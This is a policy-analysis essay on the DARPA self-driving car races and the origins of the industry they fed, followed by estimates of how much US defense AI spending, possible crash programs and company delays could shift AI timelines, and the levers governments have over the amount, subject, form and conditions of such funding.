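In the 2004 race, Carnegie Mellon's vehicle went farthest, about 7.5 miles, before it took a hairpin turn too fast. Another vehicle hit a fence, and some never moved. The Department of Defense later told Congress that many people considered the race a success because of the interest it created. A sponsor's favorable account of its own race is weak evidence, but the number of teams did nearly double for the next one.

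Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in 2005 in 6 hours and 53 minutes, averaging about 19 miles per hour. Some accounts say four vehicles finished and others say five, because only four of the five arrived within the ten-hour limit. Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* reports that those four all took less than seven and a half hours.

The 2007 race, the Urban Challenge, added traffic, and the robots had to obey California's driving rules among about three dozen human-driven cars. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won, Stanford's Junior came second and won $1 million, and Virginia Tech won $500,000 for third place.

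### Paying for results

An agency that awards grants has to choose among proposals before anyone knows which will succeed, and a group that fails still keeps the money. With a prize, the agency pays only for a result and doesn't have to guess who will achieve it. Competitors bear the risk, so they need savings, sponsors or an employer willing to pay. Prizes also need a goal that a judge can measure, such as finishing a course, so they would be a poor way to fund a theory that might become useful in twenty years.

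The prize money alone can't explain why so many people entered. If every team in 2005 had had an equal chance of winning, each team's expected winnings would have been about $10,000, far less than the cost of a robotic car. Teams also wanted publicity, experience and the satisfaction of winning. Stanford's sponsors included Volkswagen, Intel, Google and a venture capital firm.

The race cost DARPA about as much as the first phase of the ALV, which came to roughly $23 million at 2005 prices. Tweney reports in *Eyes on the Prize* that the agency estimated it spent $22 million on the Grand Challenge, including the $2 million prize and the cost of organizing and publicizing the event.

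No reliable total exists for the teams' own spending, but to match DARPA's $22 million, the 195 teams would have needed to spend an average of about $113,000 each, including the value of donated equipment and unpaid work. If only the 23 finalists spent much, they would have needed nearly $1 million each. An average of $300,000 across all the teams would bring their total to almost $59 million, or about $2.70 of research per DARPA dollar, while an average of $50,000 would bring in only 44 cents. Most of DARPA's money paid for the event itself, so how much research the race added depends almost entirely on what the teams spent and what they would otherwise have done with their time. A student who built a race car at night added to total research, but a robotics professor who put off another project to compete partly replaced research that would have happened anyway.

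The distinction between prizes and grants was also less sharp in practice, since DARPA gave some teams, including Stanford's, money in advance in 2007. The law that let the Pentagon offer prizes, 10 USC 2374a, required a senior official to approve any competition awarding more than $1 million. *R&D, DARPA style* (Kash, 2007) reports that the prize money for the 2007 race was withdrawn, and later restored, while 53 teams were preparing. Many of them evidently thought the race was worth entering anyway.

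Some of the strongest competitors had also trained on projects funded by earlier grants. Red Whittaker, who led Carnegie Mellon's teams in the races, had worked on the university's vehicles since the 1980s. The race results therefore reflected twenty years of grant-funded progress as well as anything the prize added over three years.

### What changed between 2004 and 2005

The improvement from 7.5 miles to a full course in 18 months came partly from teams having more time to prepare. DARPA had announced the first race only in 2003, and many vehicles were barely ready for it. The second course was also different, so the two distances do not measure progress on a fixed test.

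*Toward Robotic Cars*, by Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, describes how the team's car, Stanley, detected obstacles. Stanley had five laser range finders on its roof, all pointing forward. As the car moved, the software combined their measurements into a three-dimensional picture of the ground. The picture is accurate only if the software has the car's tilt exactly right. An error of one degree makes the ground 26 meters ahead appear about 45 centimeters too high or too low, so that a flat road seems to have a wall across it. Stanley's software therefore calculated the probability that an apparent obstacle was real, given the likely errors in the car's position and tilt, and marked the spot as blocked only when that probability was high enough.

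The lasers had a range of only about 26 meters, which a car traveling at 40 miles per hour covers in a second and a half. At that speed, the car would need nearly 40 meters to stop on dirt. Stanford solved this by using the laser readings to interpret camera images, which extended the car's view to as much as 200 meters. The software noted the color and texture of a patch of ground just ahead that the lasers had found to be clear, then looked for similar ground farther away. It repeated this ten times a second, so it could adapt as the desert changed from gravel to dry lake bed. The ALV had also identified roads by color, but its engineers had needed to adjust the rule by hand.

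Maps also helped. Thrun writes that DARPA supplied data on the drivable area and speed limits. Satellite positioning and motion sensors could still be off by a meter or more, so the software compared laser readings with the map and adjusted its estimate of the vehicle's position to fit. Teams couldn't rely on the map alone. DARPA warned them that it would put obstacles on the route and that "GPS navigation alone will not lead to success." It also kept the exact route secret until two hours before the start, so the teams, unlike Martin Marietta, couldn't tune their vehicles to one road.

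Stanford's car, Junior, needed sensors that covered every direction for city driving in 2007. Montemerlo (2008), the team's description of the car, lists a Velodyne laser scanner among its sensors. It spun ten times a second and scanned the surroundings along 64 lines. If a place was empty in one scan and occupied in the next, something had probably moved there, and the software began to track it.

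Thrun called the cars "still far too unreliable for practical use" and noted that no race had tested how they handled unexpected road construction, which Dickmanns's Mercedes had been unable to handle.

### From the desert to Google

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009 and put Thrun in charge. He recruited Chris Urmson, who had been the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team, and Mike Montemerlo, who had written much of Stanford's software. The team also included Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a self-balancing motorcycle in the desert races. In 2016 the project became a separate company, Waymo.

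The best-known sensor, a spinning laser, also came from a competitor. David Hall, whose company Velodyne made loudspeakers, developed it after racing in the desert. Most of the finishers in 2007 used one, and so did Google's first cars. The race gave Hall a reason to invent the device and a group of customers ready to buy it, so it did more than gather existing technology.

Other race alumni founded self-driving companies. Urmson left Google and co-founded Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks. Bryan Salesky, also on Carnegie Mellon's 2007 team, co-founded Argo AI with support from Ford. Kyle Vogt, who worked on MIT's entry for the first race, co-founded Cruise, which General Motors bought. Uber hired dozens of people from Carnegie Mellon's robotics center in 2015. Argo closed in 2022, Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service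 in 2024. Race experience clearly helped these companies, but it was not enough to make a car reliable or a business profitable.

As of late 2026, Waymo sells driverless rides in several large American cities, and Baidu and other companies run similar services in China. Most of these cars work within areas the company has mapped in detail, and staff can advise them remotely when they get stuck. The military has had less success with its original goal of making one-third of its vehicles unmanned. *DARPA Challenges Drive Dual-Use Innovation*, published by the optics society SPIE, acknowledges that this target proved "elusive" and describes how hard it is to fit commercial systems into the military's older ones.

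### A change in the patent record

If the races started an industry, patenting should have changed soon afterward. *Measuring Innovation in the Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (Zehtabchi, 2019), a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, found that autonomous vehicles' share of all first patent filings began to rise in the mid-2000s and jumped after 2010, though it was still below 0.1 percent at its peak in 2016. In the years just after 2005, almost half of the autonomous vehicle patents came from the technology sector, an unusually large share for outsiders in a mature industry.

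The races could explain the timing, but so could other factors. Zehtabchi attributes the shift mainly to AI, robotics and new services such as ride-hailing. Cheaper processors and better satellite navigation arrived in the same years. A company that applied for a patent in 2005 had probably begun the work before any vehicle finished a race. The jump after 2010 came soon after Google announced its project, so it could be an indirect effect of the races or a response by carmakers to a rich new competitor.

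Another difficulty is that, for the broader patent classes, the search selected documents by terms such as "self-driving" or "driverless" in the title or abstract. If the races made those words fashionable, the count would rise even if engineers were doing the same work as before. Universities, which built most of the successful race cars, also held only a small share of the patents.

A better test would compare companies that sponsored race teams or hired their members with similar companies that did neither. It could also compare countries. If the races caused the rise, American filings should have started rising before German and Japanese ones, whereas a worldwide fall in sensor prices would have raised all three at about the same time. Even a clear American lead would show only that companies were doing more work in the field, not how much sooner a car could drive safely without a human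 driver.

### Would Waymo exist without the races?

DARPA's officials have made large claims for the races. Brian Pierce, who directed one of the agency's offices, told Defense Media Network that many leaders of self-driving car development had competed in them. That is true, and it agrees with Tom Kalil's view that the industry came from the races. The stronger claim, that Waymo would not exist without the races, is probably also true. Its first leader and much of its early team had become known through them, and Google had sponsored one of the cars. But if another company had started a similar project in 2012, people might be taking much the same rides today. DARPA concedes that the effect "isn't easy to quantify."

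Computing was becoming cheaper regardless. In the 1970s Dickmanns expected microprocessors to become ten times faster every four to five years, and concluded that within a few decades they would be able to interpret video in real time. At that rate, a millionfold increase starting in the late 1970s would take 24 to 30 years, ending around the time of the races. The National Research Council put the computing power of DARPA's test vehicles at 100 million instructions per second in 1989 and 4.4 billion in 1996, a 44-fold increase in seven years. A race with the same prize in 1994 would very likely have had no finishers.

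Falling sensor prices support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Zehtabchi cites an industry belief that laser scanners double in resolution and halve in price every 18 months. At that rate, the price would fall about a hundredfold in ten years, and a sensor once too expensive for any taxi would become a minor part of the taxi's cost. But Hall developed his scanner for the races, so some of this fall might not have happened without them.

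Carmakers were a plausible alternative source of self-driving cars. Ford, Toyota and the parts supplier Bosch lead the list of patent holders, and Daimler-Benz had installed the measuring and control equipment in the cars that drove around Paris in 1994. Carmakers had good reasons to sell features that help a driver, such as automatic braking, but much less reason to remove the driver, which would expose them to lawsuits and might reduce the number of cars people bought. After Prometheus ended, more than ten years passed without any of them starting a project on Google's scale. This is the best evidence that the races mattered, because the companies that knew most about cars weren't making a serious attempt even though the technology for one was nearly ready.

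Without the races, a technology company would most likely have started work on self-driving cars between 2010 and 2015, when ride-hailing companies had an obvious interest in doing without drivers and deep learning greatly improved object recognition in images. The company would have found researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford and in Europe, but they would have had less experience building complete vehicles, and there might have been no suitable laser to buy.

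The races affected when industry began work on self-driving cars more than when the cars became reliable. Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, eleven years after Google began its project. Much of that time went into handling rare events. Thrun gives a figure of nearly 6 million traffic accidents a year in the United States, where people were then driving about 3 trillion miles a year, or roughly one accident every 500,000 miles. In 1995, the longest distance Dickmanns's car drove without human help was about 98 miles. Not every human intervention prevents an accident, so the comparison is inexact, but the two distances differ by a factor of about 5,000, and a 60-mile race could not show whether anyone had closed that gap.

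A project that started late would also have made up some of the lost time. In the steady-progress formula, researchers work through a backlog faster if their tools have improved. If Google's project had begun three years later, in 2012, its engineers would have had deep learning and faster graphics cards almost from the start. If that had let them work twice as fast as the actual team did in its first years, reliable service would have arrived about a year and a half late.

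The estimates in the table are judgments. The first row is for a scenario in which DARPA holds no races but continues to give ordinary grants. The second is for one without any American defense money for self-driving vehicles since 1984, including the money for Navlab and for training the people who later raced.

| What is missing | Delay to the first large industrial project (2009) | Delay to public driverless service (2020) |
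|---|---|---|
| The three races | 1 to 6 years, probably about 3 | 0 to 4 years, probably 1 to 2 |
| All US defense money for self-driving vehicles | 2 to 10 years, probably about 5 | 1 to 6 years, probably 2 to 3 |

The low ends are based on the assumption that cheap computing and sensors would have attracted a technology company almost as soon. The high ends are based on the assumption that carmakers would have stayed with driver assistance and that nobody would have developed a good 360-degree laser sensor until much later. Dickmanns and the European carmakers had much of the same knowledge by 1995, which is why the estimate in the second row isn't larger. The races also drew robotics researchers toward cars, and toward a combination of lasers and detailed maps that Waymo still uses. Some of these researchers would otherwise have worked on other machines.

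## How much defense funding could change AI timelines now

DARPA's races could matter in 2004 because no large company was seriously trying to build a self-driving car. In 2026, companies spend far more than the military on almost every kind of AI, so defense money is a much smaller share of the total. The size of that share depends on which defense spending counts as research.

### What the Pentagon spends on AI research

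*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) reports that the Defense Department requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development, testing and evaluation for fiscal 2024. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, it requested $2.2 billion for AI research and development, according to the *Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the department's second name since September 2025. The two requests may not cover the same activities, so the difference between them is a poor measure of growth.

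The same budget also includes a much larger amount, $58.5 billion, for AI and the command systems that use it. The table shows its main parts.

| Purpose | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|
| Government-owned AI computing, spread over several years | $46.0 billion |
| Putting AI into military systems and office work | $6.8 billion |
| Command-and-control systems | $2.3 billion |
| Research and development of AI methods | $2.2 billion |

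Research is less than 4 percent of the headline figure. Most of the rest would pay for the "AI Arsenal", a set of secure data centers. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes a central site for training models, regional computing centers, and small portable units for use in the field.

Budget labels obscure this distinction. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists $29.5 billion for the Arsenal, perhaps because it leaves out operating accounts. Only $4.2 billion of the request is in the procurement budget, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*. The other roughly $25 billion is labeled research and development, although it would mainly pay for computing facilities. Measuring AI research by adding up those accounts would overstate it more than tenfold.

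The true research figure could still be higher than $2.2 billion. The department also requested $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", whose details are secret, and $500 million for projects meant to show how fast it can adopt AI. If all of this were research, and none of it overlapped with the $2.2 billion, the total would be $5.1 billion.

The best-known figure for fiscal 2026 is the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems, which it had never before listed as a separate category. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* reports that $9.4 billion of it was for unmanned aircraft, so the figure mostly covers vehicles. The request for the Army's budget line for basic research in AI and machine learning was only $7.0 million that year, down from $10.3 million in 2025, according to HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence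 and Machine Learning Basic Research*. NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research, publishes yearly totals for AI, but only for nondefense agencies. China's published defense budget does not list AI research separately, so there is no comparable official figure for the Chinese military.

### How small the defense share is

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, as Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together they plan to spend up to $740 billion, more than 300 times the Pentagon's request for AI research.

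But only part of this capital spending supports AI research. It pays for buildings, chips and power equipment that last for years, and companies use much of this capacity to serve customers. Some of it, such as Amazon's warehouses, has little to do with AI. The total also excludes researchers' salaries. If companies spread the cost of the $740 billion over four years and used a fifth of the capacity for AI research, the 2026 purchases would supply about $37 billion of research computing a year, not counting salaries or equipment bought in earlier years.

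Nobody has a reliable total for the world's AI research effort, so the next table uses three possible totals. For each, it applies the steady-progress formula to a one-year loss of the full $2.2 billion, assuming that other funders replace none of it (additionality of 1), λ is 0.5, and later research continues at the same speed.

| World AI research effort per year | Defense share | Delay |
|---|---|---|
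| $50 billion | 4.4% | 8 days |
| $100 billion | 2.2% | 4 days |
| $440 billion | 0.5% | 1 day |

At a share of 0.5 percent, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.85 increases the delay from about four hours to a day and a half. Losing the money for ten years would cause a delay of about nine days. A three-week delay from losing a single year's money requires the largest share in the table, a λ of 0.85 and an additionality of 1.5. Under the steady-progress model, ordinary changes in the Pentagon's AI research budget therefore have almost no effect on when general AI capabilities arrive.

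The AI Arsenal is bigger, but it could slow private research as well as help military users. If chips are scarce, the government's purchases leave fewer for companies. Suppose the whole $46 billion, about 6 percent of the four companies' capital spending, came out of one year's private supply. Computing power for the largest models grows fivefold a year, so the companies would fall about two weeks behind. This is close to a worst case, because the department would spread its purchases over several years and chip manufacturers would have time to respond.

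### A crash program

A government frightened by a rival or a war might spend much more. If it increased the world's AI research effort by 50 percent for a year, the formula gives a gain of 2.7 months. This would cost between $50 billion and $220 billion a year, which is half of the $100 billion and $440 billion totals. In the next table, we change one input at a time.

| Input | Low value | Gain | High value | Gain |
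|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the addition | 25% | 1.4 months | 100% | 5.0 months |
| Additionality | 0.5 | 1.4 months | 1.5 | 3.9 months |
| Response of pace to effort (λ) | 0.1 | 0.5 months | 0.85 | 4.9 months |
| Later speed of research | 1 | 2.7 months | 3 | 0.9 months |

The last row matters more now than it did in past cases. If AI systems soon make research three times faster, everyone else would make up the crash program's 2.7-month lead in less than a month.

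Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated a much larger effect for a more drastic program. They assumed that the American government would merge the private companies' computing and spend as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak, which today would be about $122 billion or $244 billion a year. They calculated that by the end of 2027 the project could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, about two years ahead of the existing trend. Merging the companies' computing alone would provide about one of those years, because it would give the largest project four to five times as much computing.

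Most of the difference between two years and 2.7 months comes from the size of the program. At fourfold growth a year, a two-year lead means 16 times as much computing, while the crash program in the formula increases computing by only 50%. At recent growth rates, a 50% increase takes three to three and a half months, which is close to the formula's 2.7 months.

Berg and Ho also estimated the date of a training run, and a capability may arrive later than the computing power it needs. Engineers usually work up to a very large run through a series of smaller ones, which take time whatever the budget. Private spending has also grown enormously since their estimate in July 2025. The Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion is now a third of the four companies' planned capital spending for 2026. Not all of that spending is for AI, but companies have clearly bought part of what the national project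 was supposed to add. New money would therefore gain less time than in 2025, though merging the companies could still put one project well ahead.

Chips are the most serious physical limit. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock of AI computing would grow 2.25-fold a year through 2027, while the leading company's share of it would grow 1.5-fold. If factories are already producing all they can, a government that places huge orders gets chips other buyers would have had. The project it favors gains computing, but the orders add almost nothing to the world's total until new factories open.

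Power looks like less of an obstacle, at least in Berg and Ho's calculation. The merged project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. But power companies were already planning to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government can legally give a national project priority.

Berg and Ho do not estimate how many researchers the project would need. If higher salaries absorb as much of the new money as Goolsbee's work implies, a 50 percent increase in spending buys only 33 to 38 percent more research, and the gain falls to about two months. AI models can do some of the work of missing staff, but running them uses more of the scarce chips.

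Government offices also need time to spend the money. In 2025 Congress passed a law giving the Pentagon about $150 billion outside the regular annual bills. Almost a year later, the department had committed only half of the funds in that law, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. If a crash program used half its money in the first year and wages rose, the gain from that year would be about one month.

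As of September 2026, Congress had not provided any of the fiscal 2027 money for the AI Arsenal. The department had requested all of it through a special budget bill, so the regular House and Senate defense bills included none. *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that Senate appropriators doubted the special bill would pass. *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) adds that a separate emergency request for the Iran war had no dedicated money for AI software. Lackey's company sells such software to the military and would benefit from more funding, but the budget documents support the main point. Forecasters should not count requested money as already spent.

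### What a six-week delay costs

A delay at Anthropic, a leading AI company, provides a rough check on the size of these effects. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast collection of text and other data. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its own model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the delay. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the median estimate was a postponement of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group thinks its forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect.

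The delay is so short because Anthropic's other research continued and its competitors did not stop. In the steady-progress formula, a delay of two to three days corresponds to losing 9 to 14 percent of the world's AI research effort for six weeks. Nobody has measured how much research depended on that training run, so the formula can't confirm the estimate. Still, a six-week delay to one company's training run has about the same estimated effect as canceling a year of the Pentagon's AI research.

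The same model gives larger effects for a waiting period, which requires a company to wait before using each new model to help develop the next one. Lifland expects a 14-day wait at Anthropic, if it continues as AI takes over more of the research, to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. With a 60- to 90-day wait, the expected delays are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports a separate run of the model in which a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days.

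Waiting periods delay progress more than a single postponed training run does, because they apply to every new model and better models speed up research. A defense program that gave researchers earlier access to a better model could therefore save more time than its share of spending suggests.

These results all come from one model, so the two sources are not independent evidence. The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer slowdown, and small estimates for modest measures help its case. Even so, the reasons for the small effect are convincing. Amodei says American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He also puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If one company lost all its defense funding and fell behind, a rival would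 usually reach the same capability within months.

### Where a small share could still matter

Military robotics is the clearest exception, because companies have few other customers for drones that keep working together under attack. The department's $53.6 billion drone request includes $4.5 billion for software that lets autonomous machines cooperate, twice its request for general AI research. If defense agencies pay for half of the work on such a capability, losing a year of their money would delay it by about three and a half months. Much less of the money goes to robots with a large civilian counterpart, such as ground vehicles, which accounted for $210 million of the $13.4 billion requested for autonomy in fiscal 2026.

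The drone request also includes $16.9 billion for purchases that are partly meant to persuade manufacturers to expand. Military orders mattered a lot for IBM's early computers, which had few civilian buyers, and small combat drones are in a similar position. But companies invest in new products when they expect orders to continue, and the Senate Appropriations Committee objected that one-time money weakens this expectation. Only $1.0 billion of the drone program's funding was in the regular request. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed people at AI companies and found that they liked the Pentagon as a customer, despite its contracting rules.

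A few million dollars can also matter for a method that few others are exploring. In the chance-discovery model, if defense groups do half of the searching, losing them doubles the expected wait, even if their budget is tiny compared with private spending. Such cases are probably rare, because companies can now use AI to test many more ideas and have strong reasons to look for useful ones.

Universities are the most likely place to find neglected work, and some still depend heavily on military funding. Widder and colleagues note that Carnegie Mellon gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Defense Department. NSF and DARPA have started a program called AI Forge for research that needs both the scale of a large company and the long time horizon of a university. If neither companies nor universities would do this work alone, the program could produce much research that wouldn't otherwise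 happen, though its sponsors are not neutral judges of that.

Pentagon funding for basic research is declining, from $2.7 billion across all fields in fiscal 2025 to a requested $2.1 billion for 2027. Widder and colleagues examined calls for proposals from 2007 to 2023 and found that even those described as basic research steered applicants toward military uses. A university group that responds to such a call may change its topic without exploring a method that others have missed.

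Finally, the military can offer things that companies have trouble buying, such as sites for data centers. The Defense Department is already leasing base land to private data center builders, according to Raw Story's *'It's just not right'* (2026), which cites Politico. The Army received 200 proposals when it asked companies for ideas on data centers and other projects (Myers, *The Army wants to build a better data center*, 2026). Congress is less enthusiastic, and a provision in the House defense spending bill would require closer scrutiny of these projects (Picon, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*, 2026).

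None of this help appears in a research budget. If a base gave the leading company 5 percent more computing power than it would otherwise have, the company would be about 11 days ahead at current growth rates. That is several times the effect of the Pentagon's research money in the central example, at little direct cost to the government. But the company would gain nothing if it could have found another site in time, or if it had land and power but was waiting for chips.

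### Using the estimates in a forecast

A forecast of when some general AI capability will arrive, if based on the trend of recent years, already includes the effect of defense funding at its present level. Moving the date earlier to account for the Pentagon's current programs would count them twice, so only a change in funding calls for an adjustment. If the Pentagon doubled or canceled its AI research budget for a year, the date would move by a few days, far less than the uncertainty in any such forecast.

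A crash program should be a separate scenario. If a program that would save 2.7 months has a 10 percent chance of happening, the forecaster would put 90 percent of the weight on the end of June and 10 percent on early April. Averaging the two dates moves the forecast by only eight days and hides the possibility that officials most need to prepare for. A merger of the leading companies should be a third scenario, since its effect could be a year or more.

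How much weight these scenarios get should depend on what governments have done. In *IV. The Project*, an essay from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the American security agencies would become heavily involved in building advanced AI around 2026 or 2027. As of December 2026, the Pentagon has requested its own data centers, but the leading companies still run separate, competing projects. An order giving one project first claim on the country's chips would be a good reason to raise the probability of a crash program, and a much stronger one than a large budget request.

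Applying the military's old share of AI funding to the present would be the worst mistake. If defense still paid for 75 percent of AI research, the share in one estimate for 1964 to 1974, losing that money for a year would delay AI by six months, about 200 times the delay at a share of 0.5 percent. The opposite mistake is to use the 0.5 percent share for a capability that mainly the military wants, such as cooperating combat drones. A forecaster who did so would expect a delay of one day instead of three and a half months.

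## What governments can change through defense research funding

Governments can change the defense budgets that forecasters must take as given. They can raise or lower the amount, fund different subjects, distribute the money in another form, or attach conditions to it.

### The amount

In the United States, the president proposes the defense research budget and Congress decides it. Canceling the Pentagon's $2.2 billion in AI research funding for one year would delay general AI by about four days if the world's research effort is worth $100 billion. Most of the money goes to people who don't determine how quickly general AI arrives. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the government as a large customer for a technology it "cannot replicate", because private companies built the leading models and the data centers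 that run them. The cut would delay the work of university groups and military robotics by much more than four days.

A cut to defense research funding can also fail to reduce military spending on AI. After Congress restricted military research in 1969, DARPA kept funding AI under the heading of applications. Today much of the military's AI spending is outside the research accounts. Lackey explains that commands buy most of their planning software from the operations and maintenance budget, which also pays for training and repairs. A research cut would not affect those purchases. The Iran war has constrained them, though not as part of any effort to slow AI.

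Governments would affect timelines more by refusing a crash program than by canceling existing research. A program that raised the world's AI research effort by 50 percent for a year would bring capabilities forward by about 2.7 months, roughly 20 times the effect of canceling the existing research budget for a year. Refusing it would also take no money from any existing laboratory.

But a refusal lasts only until the next scare, as DARPA's large funding increase in 1983 shows. Congress may also never vote on a crash program as a whole, because a government could assemble one from separate orders for chips, data centers and electricity, each with its own justification. To be able to refuse, a legislature would have to review those orders together.

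### The subject

Agencies and their program managers choose most research subjects, within priorities that the president and Congress set. The historical evidence that governments can redirect research is stronger than the evidence that they can accelerate it. SRI's researchers moved from neural networks to symbolic AI when funding shifted the same way, and inventors in countries with national AI policies changed the kind of patents they filed.

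Moving money from a large research field to a small one can speed up the small field considerably while barely slowing the large one. Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on testing AI systems, and the Pentagon moves $500 million there from general AI research. Spending on testing research grows by half, so in the steady-progress formula, a year of the extra funding brings that research forward by 2.7 months. General AI research, with total spending of $100 billion a year, loses about a day. The gain would be smaller in practice, because some of the money would go to higher pay rather than more research.

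The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on June 5, directs agencies to prioritize research on the reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability of AI. It also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range for national security uses. Both directives depend on funding from Congress.

DARPA already funds work of this kind. Its AI Quantified program, opened to proposals in 2024, is testing whether mathematics can guarantee what an AI system will be able to do, so that users don't have to rely on its past successes. In another DARPA effort, the AI Cyber Challenge, teams built AI systems that find and repair security flaws in widely used software without human help. In the final round in 2025, by DARPA's count, the systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real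 flaws. The top three teams shared $8.5 million.

Some of this work speeds up capabilities too. A system that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Reliability is itself a capability, particularly for AI that works through long tasks alone. If a task has 100 steps and a system gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it finishes the whole task without an error 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it does so 90 percent of the time. A research program that achieved this improvement for the sake of assurance would also make AI much more useful as a commercial product.

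Steerability has the same problem. The memorandum defines it as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, which makes the system more useful to whoever sets them. Controllability, defined as the ability to monitor and correct a system, probably adds less to what the system can do. Research on measuring failures probably also adds less than research on removing them, though developers will use the measurements to decide what to fix. A government that cared more about the direction of AI development than its speed would fund monitoring and measurement first.

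### What the grant calls ask for

Redirecting funding toward safety is only one option, and most of the Pentagon's calls for research proposals have other goals. Widder and colleagues started with 46,175 calls from the government's public grants database and narrowed them to 7,187 Defense Department documents from late 2007 to late 2023. They used software to search the text, sort it by topic and match calls that the department reissued from year to year, then read a selection closely.

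Their central claim is that even money for basic research enlists academics in military aims. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, for example, asks for ambitious "blue sky" research and quotes a definition of basic research that excludes specific applications. But it also requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs, and lists training students for the defense workforce among its goals. An Army call to historically Black colleges suggests that research on laser sensing could help aim artillery. Applicants learn to think about their research problems in military terms because this improves their chances of funding.

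Widder and colleagues also argue that the label "basic" lets researchers avoid moral questions about how others will use their work. Carnegie Mellon's computer science school distinguished weapons research from other research, but did not count an autonomous military vehicle called Crusher as weapons research because the university had not put any weapons on it.

Academics also influence the agencies, which build their plans around what academics tell them is becoming possible. Widder and colleagues use the phrase "one small problem" for a recurring pattern in which a funding call praises the progress of a military technology, admits that a difficulty remains and offers more money to solve it. Reliability fits this pattern well. A program to make autonomous weapons dependable could count as safety research and also remove the main reason not to use them.

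The study is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but weaker evidence of what researchers did. It examines calls for proposals rather than the grants awarded, and Widder and colleagues say that they chose documents for interpretation, not to measure how common each pattern was. Like Haigh's "brilliant boondogglers" of the 1950s, some of today's applicants may add a paragraph about the battlefield to a project they would have done anyway. A direct test would compare the later papers of researchers who narrowly won a grant with those of researchers who narrowly lost it. If the winners moved toward military topics and the losers did not, the money changed what the winners studied, not just how they described it.

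### The form

Program managers usually decide how to award the money, within contracting laws that Congress writes. Among award methods, open calls have the best supporting evidence, because the Air Force's open competitions helped their winners and its conventional competitions did not.

Companies also like the freedom to propose their own ideas. Bowne, who wanted to help the Pentagon attract more AI companies, concluded that they dislike fixed requirements and want contracts they can negotiate and revise as the work goes on. But an open call gives a government the least say over what people build, which is a problem if it cares more about directing the work than speeding it up.

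A contract that specifies the product gives a government the most control, but only over that product. This may be enough for a testing tool that has no commercial market. A prize lets the sponsor set the goal of the contest but gives it little control over what happens afterward. For example, DARPA's races for self-driving vehicles did more to advance self-driving taxis than combat vehicles.

Shared tests and data can steer a whole field, including laboratories that receive no defense money. Widder and colleagues, who include Sireesh Gururaja, cite earlier research by Gururaja and others which found that the Pentagon's switch from patient funding to frequent benchmarks changed the course and culture of language research. The effect depends on what the test rewards. Suppose one system completes 90 of 100 tasks and makes a dangerous error in five others, while a second completes 80 and makes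 one dangerous error. If each completed task earns a point, the first system wins by 90 to 80. If each dangerous error loses ten points, the second wins by 70 to 40. Changing the scoring costs almost no money, and every team that wants a good score has to respond.

The ratings in the table are judgments based on the historical cases and the Air Force results.

| Form | Control over direction | Effect on speed | How it can fail |
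|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | Low | High for the winners | Pays for work companies would have done anyway |
| Specified contract | High, for one product | Low | Produces something nobody else uses |
| Prize | High, for one measurable goal | High if the technology is nearly ready | Rewards winning the contest, not reliable use |
| Shared tests and data | High, across a field | Moderate, mostly on what the test measures | Narrows research to the test |

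For a government with this priority, the best choice seems to be funding shared tests of reliability, along with contracts that specify tools companies have no reason to build. The tests would need hidden material that changes regularly, as in DARPA's speech evaluations.

### The conditions

A funder can also decide who may read the results, what safety checks the work must pass and how people may use it. Carnegie Mellon by default requires that researchers be free to publish military-funded work, with exceptions mainly for separate units that do restricted projects. Publication speeds up other researchers' work. Speech researchers, for example, could use Baum and Eagon's code-breaking mathematics because the two had published it.

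Secrecy can slow the development of a capability, but it hides safety results and mistakes as well as dangerous methods. A government could require researchers to publish test methods and failures while restricting techniques that mainly help attackers. However, a detailed account of a failure sometimes also shows readers how to cause it.

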